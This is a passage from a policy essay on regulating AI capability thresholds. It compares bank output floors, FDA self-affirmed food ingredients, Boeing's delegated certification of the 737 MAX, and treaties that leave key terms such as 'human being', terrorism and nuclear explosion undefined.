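In the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), supervisors acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights and that nobody can reliably model some kinds of asset. They withdrew internal models for certain assets and set minimum values for some of the estimates. They also added an output floor. If *M* is a bank's total risk-weighted assets according to its own models, and *S* is the total according to the regulators' standardised method, the bank must use

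max(*M*, 0.725 × *S*).

The table shows three invented banks whose assets all come to €100 billion under the standardised method. Each needs capital of 10 per cent.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the bank's own models | €80 billion | €70 billion | €60 billion |
| Floor | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Total the bank must use | €80 billion | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion |
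| Capital required | €8 billion | €7.25 billion | €7.25 billion |
| Capital added by the floor | None | €0.25 billion | €1.25 billion |

The floor binds for Banks B and C because their models produce less than 72.5 per cent of the standardised total. It limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but below that level the model's result no longer affects how much capital the bank needs. If Bank C found that its loans were riskier than it had thought and raised its own total to €70 billion, it would need no extra capital.

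The floor also applies only to the total. Suppose a bank's mortgages come to €40 billion under the standardised method and €15 billion under its own model, while its company loans come to €60 billion under both. Its own total of €75 billion is above the floor, so the floor doesn't raise it, although the bank's mortgage figure is less than 40 per cent of the standardised one. A common minimum for AI would have the same weakness if developers could average their results across biology, cyberattacks and automated research, so it would have to apply to each area separately.

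A floor works only if firms don't control the figure it is based on. For one class of complex trades, regulators had already based a floor on a supposedly standardised charge. But all the banks in the second exercise calculated that charge with their own models, and it varied more than any other measure. A legal capability threshold would have the same flaw if each developer designed the test used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

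The committee meant the output floor to start at 50 per cent in 2022 and reach 72.5 per cent on 1 January 2027. The EU and Britain will both miss that date. The EU started in 2025 and will reach the full level in 2030. EY's *Output floor* explains that the European floor applies mainly to a banking group as a whole, not to each subsidiary. Britain will start on 1 January 2027, with internal models for market risk following a year later, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* gives 2030 as the end of the British phase-in. The PRA, the British regulator, defends the floor in *PS1/26* (2026) partly as a way to put banks that use models and banks that don't on a more equal footing.

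The largest American banks currently calculate risk with both standardised weights and their own models. In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed a single, largely standardised calculation (Orrick, 2026). The proposal would end internal models for credit and operational risk but keep them for market risk, where no output floor would apply (Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). The standardised weights would be less crude than the old ones, with mortgage requirements, for instance, depending on the size of the loan relative to the property's value (OCC's *Bulletin 2026-9*, 2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the month.

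Taking the calculation away from the banks has not made the American rules stricter. Federal Reserve staff estimated that this proposal and two others released with it would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8 per cent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). A government that sets an AI threshold could likewise make it looser than some developers' own.

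### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

Since 1958 American companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use. This exception, known as GRAS, meant regulators didn't have to approve ingredients such as vinegar. But a company can also apply it to a new ingredient, on the advice of experts it has chosen. The company can choose to send the FDA a notice explaining its reasoning, and the agency may reply that it has no questions. If the company sends no notice, the FDA may never learn of the decision.

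The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2010 that the FDA could not ensure the safety of all these decisions because it generally had no information about the ones companies did not report to it. The office also found that the FDA had issued no guidance on conflicts of interest among the experts.

Neltner and colleagues (2013) then examined who had made the safety decision in 451 notices sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 22 per cent of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13 per cent, and a panel selected by the manufacturer or the consulting firm in 64 per cent. Companies had submitted these notices voluntarily, so the decisions they didn't report were probably no more independent. These findings don't show that the ingredients were unsafe.

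In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. Investigators never proved that the flour was the cause. The FDA had to assess the flour after people had already eaten it, and took until May 2024 to announce that the evidence did not support treating it as generally recognised as safe.

In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending the route that lets companies decide an ingredient is safe without notifying the agency (NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026)). A draft rule went to the White House budget office that December (JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*). The FDA published the proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December (FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026)).

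The proposal would make companies report their decisions, with seven exceptions (Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*). Companies could still sell an ingredient without waiting for approval, both before they sent the notice and while the FDA reviewed it (AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?*). For ingredients already on sale, they could use a shorter form and would not have to supply the safety data at first (Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*).

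Even this modest change will be slow. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* reports that the rule would take effect 60 days after its final publication, and companies would then have another 18 months to comply. If the FDA published the final rule on 1 July 2027, companies would have to start notifying it around the end of February 2029. Lawyers at AGG expect a serious court challenge, partly because the FDA has doubted that it can require these notices. Beveridge & Diamond note that the FDA has also reversed its long-held position that mandatory notices would take up too many resources.

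SB 53 already requires more openness than the FDA is proposing, but only for models above its compute threshold. If a capable model was trained with slightly less compute, California officials depend on the company to volunteer what it knows, much as the FDA does with an unreported ingredient.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. For decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to make some of the checks on its behalf. Under a system it introduced in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages these employees. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them at Boeing.

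The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS activated repeatedly on both flights, the pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

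Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to catastrophic failures, and the limit for failures classed as "major" is about 10,000 times higher, at one in 100,000. Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that this assumption had not adequately allowed for the many alarms the crew would face at the same time.

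Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic, according to the September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

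The committee also described commercial pressure on Boeing, which was racing to catch up with a competing Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave the company a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

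The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft but judged that it could wait. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told airlines to remind pilots of the right procedure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, was less critical of the original certification. It thought FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if anyone had fully explained what it did, but Boeing had spread the details across many documents.

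The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each authorised employee individually, and managers who interfere with their work risk penalties. The agency can't delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. An equivalent for AI would let a developer run its own trial of novices, but only after a regulator had reviewed the assumptions that connect the trial's results to real attacks.

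### Requiring a plan

The same act requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a documented process for finding hazards and dealing with them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the general theory behind such requirements. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as an emissions limit. It can also require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan, as SB 53 does.

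Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescribing results is usually better if the regulator can measure them cheaply, because firms can then find the least expensive way to comply. Prescribing technology works if firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. Planning requirements make most sense if neither condition holds. American food safety rules require each plant to identify where contamination could occur and set limits at those points, because a canning factory and a fish processor face different hazards and an inspector can't test every tin for bacteria.

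Planning still needs supervision, because a firm can write a plan to satisfy the inspector and then ignore the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this is most likely where the firm's interests diverge from the public's. To check that meat plants' plans worked, the Department of Agriculture also limited how many samples could contain salmonella. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not shut down a beef processor merely for failing that limit, partly because the bacteria might have been in the meat before it reached the plant. The ruling left the plans in place but removed much of the department's check on whether they worked.

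The best-known later evidence comes from 14 American states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants and found that those covered by the laws cut their releases more than the others, by roughly 30 per cent, although the effect faded after about six years. That is a good result for laws that require so little, but the factories reported their own releases, and using fewer chemicals often saves money. AI developers are less likely to find that their safest option is also the cheapest.

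*Leashes, Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) has since recommended management-based regulation for AI because AI systems have many uses and change quickly. Frontier models fit the theory fairly well, since regulators can't measure how many catastrophes a company has prevented. It is less clear that the companies differ enough to need separate plans. A handful of developers build similar models with similar methods and worry about the same few dangers, which favours at least some common requirements.

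### What carries over to AI

Like the firms in all these industries, AI developers know things that their regulators don't and have commercial reasons to judge themselves leniently. Schuett and colleagues advise keeping rules abstract and oversight close, which assumes that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Bank supervisors and the FAA tried roughly this approach. Supervisors approved the models that later gave such different answers, and the FAA accepted Boeing's classification of MCAS. Regulators may still be better at assessing companies than at writing rules, but these cases suggest that the approach needs a lot of oversight. Bommasani and colleagues similarly found that in consumer products and energy, relying on industry expertise worked best when outsiders could independently verify the safety claims.

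The comparison is weakest on feedback, because a regulator can check a bank's risk estimates against results much sooner than an AI developer's. If a bank with 10,000 loans estimates that 1 per cent will default each year and the true figure is 2 per cent, about 200 borrowers default instead of 100, and an examiner can start to question the estimate within a year. An AI developer might estimate that its model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year when the true chance is one in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9 per cent if the developer is right and 90.4 per cent if it is wrong, so a decade without one would give the regulator almost no evidence about which estimate was correct.

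Aircraft accidents are also rare, but investigators recover the wreckage, regulators can ground the fleet, and engineers can fix the fault before the aircraft fly again. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights are already public or stolen.

This difference weakens the case for leaving limits to developers, since nobody could discover their errors as researchers discovered the German banks'. It also weakens the case for a precise limit set by government, because officials would lack the same data. It favours methods that don't depend on counting disasters, such as the Basel exercise. A regulator could send several developers the same file on an invented model, including a trial in which it raised novices' success rate from 20 to 32 per cent. Each would say whether the model had crossed the developer's own biological threshold and what safeguards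 it would need, without having to reveal anything about its real models.

If developers resembled the banks, they would agree on which of two models was more dangerous but not on whether either was too dangerous to release. The regulator would then know how much of the disagreement came from the thresholds, and could decide whether a common minimum was worth setting. It would have to be careful about publishing the developers' typical answer. The Basel Committee considered giving banks benchmark estimates for borrowers who rarely default, but warned that banks might treat these as safe harbours, making their estimates more alike but lowering capital requirements overall.

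## International bans that leave definitions to states

Unlike bank regulators, treaty negotiators can't bind those who object to their text. When delegations agree that something should be illegal but disagree on how to define it, they can keep negotiating, ban only the part they agree on, or adopt the ban and leave the disputed term undefined. This last option lets each government sign without giving up its position at home. How much the ban still prohibits depends on which term is left undefined and on what each government stands to gain from its own reading.

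### Cloning and the "human being"

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. On 12 January 1998, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature. Its main clause, reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*, prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead.

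The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) explains that "genetically identical" means sharing the same nuclear gene set. Nuclear transfer, the method used to clone Dolly the sheep, puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The clone gets nearly all its genes from the body cell, but a few dozen genes outside the nucleus come from the egg. If the definition had included those genes, someone who cloned a person could have argued that the copy was not genetically identical.

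The drafters left "human being" undefined. The report records a decision "to leave it to domestic law to define the scope of the expression". The only reason it gives is consistency with the parent treaty, the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which also left the term undefined. The drafters probably did this because any definition would have committed every party to a view on when human life begins, a question on which European states' abortion and embryo research laws also differ.

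The Netherlands used this freedom when it signed in May 1998. Its declaration, recorded in the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2023), limits the term to "a human being who has been born".

How a state defines "human being" affects whether the protocol bans research on cloned embryos, but not whether it bans cloning to produce a child. Suppose a laboratory makes ten embryos by nuclear transfer and destroys them after five days to obtain stem cells. It has broken the ban ten times if national law says that a human being exists from the first cell, but not at all on the Dutch reading, because it never tried to create anyone who would be born. If the laboratory instead makes one embryo to implant in a womb, it breaks the ban on either reading, even if the pregnancy fails, because the protocol covers any intervention "seeking" to create a human being.

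The drafters intended roughly this division. In their report, they accept the cloning of cells, leave the use of embryonic cells in cloning to a later protocol on embryos, and apply the ban to the cloning of human beings. In the meantime, they rely on Article 18 of the parent convention, which forbids creating human embryos for research. By 2023 the Council had adopted four protocols to the convention, none of them on embryos.

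Article 18 also leaves "embryo" undefined. Spain is a party to both treaties, and the Spanish Parliament's *Law 14/2007, of 3 July, on Biomedical Research* (2007) bans creating embryos solely for experiments. But it defines both an embryo and a "pre-embryo", the stage up to 14 days, by reference to a fertilised egg. In nuclear transfer no sperm fertilises the egg, so the same article of the law can ban creating embryos for research and allow scientists to obtain stem cells by nuclear transfer.

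The Spanish definition is public, each such project needs official authorisation and a favourable report from a national commission, and another Spanish law bans reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a child. These facts weaken the objection a critic could raise, that Spain uses its definition to evade the ban. States also don't always use the freedom they claim. The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 banned creating embryos for research, although the government's reading of the protocol would have allowed it.

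Not every member of the Council has joined the protocol, even though it leaves the term open. Twenty-four of the 46 member states have ratified it and nine have only signed it, according to Verdragenbank's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Netherlands is one of the nine, so it has declared how it interprets a ban that does not yet bind it.

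Britain and Germany have not signed the protocol. A state can join it only if it has signed the parent convention, which contains firmer rules, such as the one on creating embryos. In 1999 a British minister told the UK Parliament that the government fully supported the protocol's principles but would not sign a convention while it was still consulting on the provisions. Letting states define "human being" for themselves could not resolve objections to the convention's rules.

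### "Inasmuch as"

The United Nations began work on a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Governments agreed that nobody should clone a child but disagreed about therapeutic cloning, which produces embryos for stem cells and possible treatments. According to The New Atlantis, an American journal, Costa Rica, the United States and more than 50 other countries demanded a ban on both kinds of cloning, while a group led by Belgium opposed the broader ban. In November 2004 the General Assembly's legal committee gave up on a treaty and decided to draft a non-binding declaration.

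Both groups could have signed a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but Costa Rica's side would have seen it as harmful even as a first step. If a cloned embryo is already a human life, a treaty that forbids only implanting it appears to accept destroying it in a laboratory.

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asks states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let a state allow any cloning it considers compatible with human dignity.

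South Africa's delegate said the declaration's wording was deliberately ambiguous, to protect states that wanted to continue their research, according to the United Nations press release on the vote. South Africa considered therapeutic cloning consistent with the text because its purpose was to protect human life. Thailand also thought each state should decide for itself. A South Korean health official found the wording vague enough to let embryo research continue, the Progress Educational Trust's *UN cloning declaration will achieve little* reported. But the UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008) gave the opposite reading, that the Assembly had declared all cloning incompatible with human dignity.

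The ambiguity did not produce agreement. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, so only 44 per cent of members supported it. Britain and the Netherlands voted against it because people could read it as a total ban. Spain, already bound by the European protocol, also voted against it and asked for "human being" in place of "human life". Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the text lacked consensus.

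The European wording, even though it was binding, was safer for a government that wanted to continue embryo research. The explanatory report states who defines the term, so a Spanish scientist can check Spanish law. The declaration leaves unclear whether each state may choose its own reading or only one is correct. Britain could reasonably fear that opponents of its research would later cite the declaration as a worldwide condemnation.

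### A duty to punish terrorism

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state. It requires them to ensure that "such terrorist acts are established as serious criminal offences in domestic laws" (quoted in Castillo's 2026 guide for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, *Defining terrorism*). The resolution does not define a terrorist act.

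Governments had been trying for decades to agree on a definition of terrorism. A 1937 League of Nations treaty defined it as criminal acts directed against a state and intended to create "a state of terror", but only British India ratified the treaty and it never took effect. A UN committee began work towards a comprehensive treaty in 1996, and the talks stalled over the definition, according to *Fact Sheet No. 32* (2026), a guide to human rights and counter-terrorism. One recurring dispute is whether the term should cover people who fight for national independence.

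States agreed on treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft and taking hostages. These treaties describe what a person does, so governments can support them without deciding whose cause is just. The Security Council could have limited the new duty it imposed on states to the acts in those treaties, but it wanted to cover attacks of any kind at once, and it left each government to decide what else to treat as terrorism.

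Human Rights Watch (2012) counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the previous 11 years. At least 51 countries had such laws before that period. Many of the new definitions of terrorism were broad. Castillo cites a 2006 study by the legal scholar Ben Saul, now the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, which found more than a hundred definitions of terrorism in treaties, national laws and academic works.

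A Turkish court convicted two students of membership in an armed group and sentenced them to eight years and five months in prison after they unfurled a banner demanding free education and joined other peaceful protests. In January 2012 an Ethiopian court convicted three journalists and two opposition politicians of terrorist offences, based mainly on online articles critical of the government and telephone calls about peaceful protests. Between 2007 and 2011, British police stopped and searched over half a million people without reasonable suspicion, and none of them was found guilty of a terrorist offence.

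Resolution 1373 does not explain all of this. The British searches resulted from police powers at least as much as from a definition, and governments passed sweeping security laws after attacks long before 2001, as France did after an anarchist bombed its National Assembly in 1893. But Human Rights Watch found that officials often cited the resolution to justify abusive laws. In 2009 Navanethem Pillay, the UN's human rights chief, said the resolution had had "a very serious negative impact on human rights". Other governments used the same freedom with restraint. Norway refused to broaden its definition after an extremist killed 77 people there in 2011.

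The cloning protocol and Resolution 1373 both leave a central term to national law, but they give governments opposite incentives in defining it. The protocol restricts a government's own scientists, so a government that wants more embryo research benefits from a narrow definition of a human being. Resolution 1373 requires governments to punish other people, and a government can gain more power over its critics by defining terrorism broadly.

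The Security Council offered guidance in Resolution 1566 in October 2004, a month after the siege of a school in Beslan, Russia. The resolution describes criminal acts that meet three conditions together:

- the person intends to kill, cause serious injury or take hostages;
- the purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting;
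- the act is already an offence under one of the treaties on terrorism.

The Turkish students' banner does not meet the first condition, so a court applying this description could not have treated it as terrorism. A bank robber who takes hostages only to escape would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

But the Council did not call the description a definition or tell states to repeal broader definitions. Many parliaments had already passed their laws by then. The description has been more useful as a benchmark for the courts and treaty bodies that review national definitions.

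Castillo's proposal also starts from serious violence against civilians, and expressly excludes peaceful protest, strikes and humanitarian work. In March 2026 the UN Human Rights Council debated a new model definition of terrorism from Saul. In *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*, Fuhrer (2026) reports broad agreement that the world urgently needed a precise definition, almost 25 years after the Security Council required states to punish terrorism without defining it.

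### How small is a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but does not define an explosion. The omission matters because weapons laboratories use conventional explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium. No self-sustaining chain reaction begins in a subcritical experiment, while in a hydronuclear experiment one begins but dies out almost at once, and may release less energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

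Early in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some very small tests legal. Their preferred limits ranged from about two kilograms of TNT for the United States to more than a hundred tonnes for France. Each limit suited the state that proposed it, and many states without nuclear weapons saw any limit above zero as permission to continue testing. In August 1995 France and the United States both accepted a limit of zero.

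A zero-yield limit seemed to make a definition of "nuclear explosion" unnecessary. A technical definition would also have required governments to discuss secret experiments, and a list of banned experiments might have implied that all others were legal. Unlike the cloning protocol, however, the treaty does not let each state choose its own definition. Its supporters maintain that the negotiators shared an understanding that subcritical experiments are legal and any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction is not.

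In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it. American critics of the treaty have also argued that Russia may never have accepted the American meaning of zero. A written definition could have settled this second dispute, over what Russia had agreed to, but not the first, over what it had done.

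Defining a nuclear explosion in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would not have made hydronuclear tests any easier to detect. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, although it often detects smaller ones. A hydronuclear test equivalent to two kilograms of TNT is 500,000 times smaller than that. Inspectors could look for other evidence on site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and that cannot happen until several more states, including the United States and China, ratify it.

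An earlier treaty did set a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. The limit was clear, but neither side could confidently apply it to the other's tests. American scientists had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves, which lose different amounts of energy in different kinds of rock, so the two governments argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The United States ratified the treaty only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

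### Weapons defined by their purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state that grows tonnes of it for no peaceful reason breaks the ban. Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or made in 1972.

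The weakness is that an inspector can see a fermenter but not how its owner intends to use it. A state can also describe weapons work as defence. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. The American government said it needed to understand the threat. Critics replied that the convention separately bans equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, whatever the builder's reason.

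The Soviet Union committed the most serious known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It helped draft the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. No plausible definition would have made that programme legal, and the convention had no inspectors who could have exposed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose and provides for inspections. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. A waterworks can therefore store chlorine legally, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town. International investigators found that Syria's air force did this after Syria joined the convention. A ban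 limited to listed chemicals could easily have left out chlorine because it has so many ordinary uses.

The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, but these mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The strictest schedule covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and each state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. States can change the schedules without amending the whole treaty. A change recommended by the convention's executive council passes unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the conference of all the parties decides.

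They first used this power after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not list. The attack was still illegal under the purpose-based definition, because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. But states had no specific duty to declare these chemicals, and inspectors had less to check. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule under two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

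The convention permits the use of chemicals for "law enforcement" but does not define that purpose. Until 2021, this left each state largely free to decide how far the exception went. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died, mostly from the gas. In December 2021 the conference of the parties decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that law enforcement does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

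### Counting submunitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases many smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some of them fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts a weapon that meets five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
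- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic device that destroys it if it fails to explode;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Several governments had wanted to exempt submunitions with a low failure rate instead. One was the M85, which is designed to destroy itself if it does not explode on impact. Its supporters claimed a failure rate of about 1 per cent or less, but researchers who surveyed sites in Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006 estimated that about 10 per cent had failed. For a shell that releases 49 submunitions, a 10 per cent failure rate leaves about five on the ground, while a 1 per cent rate leaves about one for every two shells. The finding damaged the case for a test that manufacturers would run under good conditions, whereas anyone with a specimen can count and weigh the submunitions.

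The exemption covers the German SMArt 155 shell, which contains two large submunitions that search for vehicles. It does not cover the American CBU-105 bomb, which releases ten canisters with four sensor-guided warheads each. The exact limits are arbitrary, since a weapon with nine submunitions is not much safer than one with ten, and designers can make weapons that only just meet them. But any weapon that qualifies must have only a few large, guided submunitions, which is roughly what the negotiators wanted to allow.

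### Membership, clarity and evasion

| Text | How it treats the key term | Who has accepted it | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning protocol | National law defines "human being" | 24 European states | Define the term to exclude embryos |
| Resolution 1373 | Does not define terrorism | Binds every UN member | Use the duty to punish dissent |
| Test-ban treaty | Bans all nuclear explosions without defining them | More than 180 signatories, but not in force | Run tests too small to detect |
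| Biological Weapons Convention | Defines weapons by purpose | More than 180 parties | Call the work defensive, or hide it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Defines weapons by purpose and adds lists | 193 parties | Rely on a permitted purpose, or hide the work |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Sets limits on number, weight and design | About 110 parties | Stay out, or build an exempt weapon |

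How much states want to keep a weapon seems to affect treaty membership more than how precisely the treaty defines the weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which uses exact numbers in its definition, has far fewer parties than the two conventions in the table with purpose-based definitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it, and all three wanted to keep their cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States supported a separate agreement that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The talks failed, largely because about 50 governments considered that limit too weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention is longer and more intrusive than the cluster treaty, yet almost every state has joined, probably because most governments had decided they could do without chemical weapons.

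The cloning negotiations are better evidence of what negotiators can gain by leaving a term undefined, because the same dispute arose at the Council of Europe and the UN. The Council of Europe obtained a binding ban within a year of Dolly's announcement by leaving the status of embryos to each state. The UN's members debated that question for about four years without agreeing on a treaty. However, the Council of Europe's members were fewer and more alike, and the states that demanded a total ban at the UN would probably not have accepted the European wording either.

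A state can also change an open definition without the other parties' agreement. Spain's parliament could redefine an embryo by ordinary legislation, and the other parties to the cloning protocol would have no vote. But moving the cluster munitions limit from ten to twelve would require an amendment approved by two-thirds of the parties voting, and it would bind only the states that accepted it. The chemical weapons schedules fall between these extremes, since the parties can update them together without reopening the treaty.

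Negotiators can instead leave a term partly open. The cloning protocol could have stated that "human being" includes at least anyone who has been born, while leaving each state free to protect embryos too. That minimum would have required no concession from the Netherlands and would have stopped a later government from adopting an even narrower reading. A minimum definition of terrorism would have done little to help the Turkish students, because their government's definition was too broad. They needed an upper limit on what a state may call terrorism, which Resolution 1566 could have supplied if the Security Council had made it binding.

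## How courts and treaty bodies limit national definitions

When a state defines an open term for itself, a court, a committee of experts or another government may later say that the definition is too narrow. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions about how far states may decide for themselves what counts as a human embryo or a human life.

### One meaning for every member state

In 1998 the European Union adopted a directive on biotechnology patents, which each member state had to write into its own law. It forbids patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes" but does not define an embryo. Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist, held a German patent on immature nerve cells that were grown from embryonic stem cells and might treat Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent, and the courts asked the Court of Justice of the European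 Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, what "human embryo" meant.

The CJEU ruled in *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011) that "human embryo" had one meaning throughout the EU. Courts must normally interpret a term in EU law the same way everywhere, as an "autonomous concept", unless the law expressly refers to national law for its meaning. The European cloning protocol, by contrast, leaves the undefined term "human being" to national law. Whether states can define a term the law leaves undefined therefore depends on the legal system's default rule.

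The judges also reasoned that if each state defined an embryo for itself, inventors could apply for patents wherever the definition was narrowest. The directive gave states wide discretion over its general exclusion of inventions contrary to public policy or morality, but none over the specific uses it listed.

The judges defined "embryo" broadly because the directive was meant to protect human dignity. Their definition covered any fertilised human egg, an egg that had undergone nuclear transfer, and an unfertilised egg that scientists had stimulated to divide without sperm (parthenogenesis). The Spanish definition, which refers to a fertilised egg, was narrower. The judges also excluded inventions from patenting if they depended on destroying embryos, even if the application never mentioned embryos, because applicants could otherwise have avoided the ban by "skilful drafting".

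The ruling applied only to patents. Spain could still let its scientists obtain stem cells by nuclear transfer, but it could not grant a patent on an invention that required destroying the embryo.

The judges accurately described their method as interpreting a law, not answering medical or ethical questions, but their ruling still settled a moral dispute for patent law in every member state, including those whose parliaments might have chosen differently. A court can do this more easily in the EU than under an ordinary treaty, because a directive can bind a government that voted against it. Governments that expect a court to impose one meaning on a treaty can insist that the text leave the definition to national law, or they can decline to join.

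### A common test with local fact-finding

The CJEU's 2011 definition of an embryo included eggs activated by parthenogenesis. For that reason, the British patent office in August 2012 refused two patent applications from International Stem Cell Corporation, on stem cells from such eggs and on synthetic corneas made from those cells.

The company appealed, arguing that the eggs could never become people. They contain no paternal DNA, which an embryo needs to form the tissues that support a pregnancy, and human eggs of this kind had developed for only about five days. The head of the patent office acknowledged that the written submissions in the Brüstle case might have misdescribed the science.

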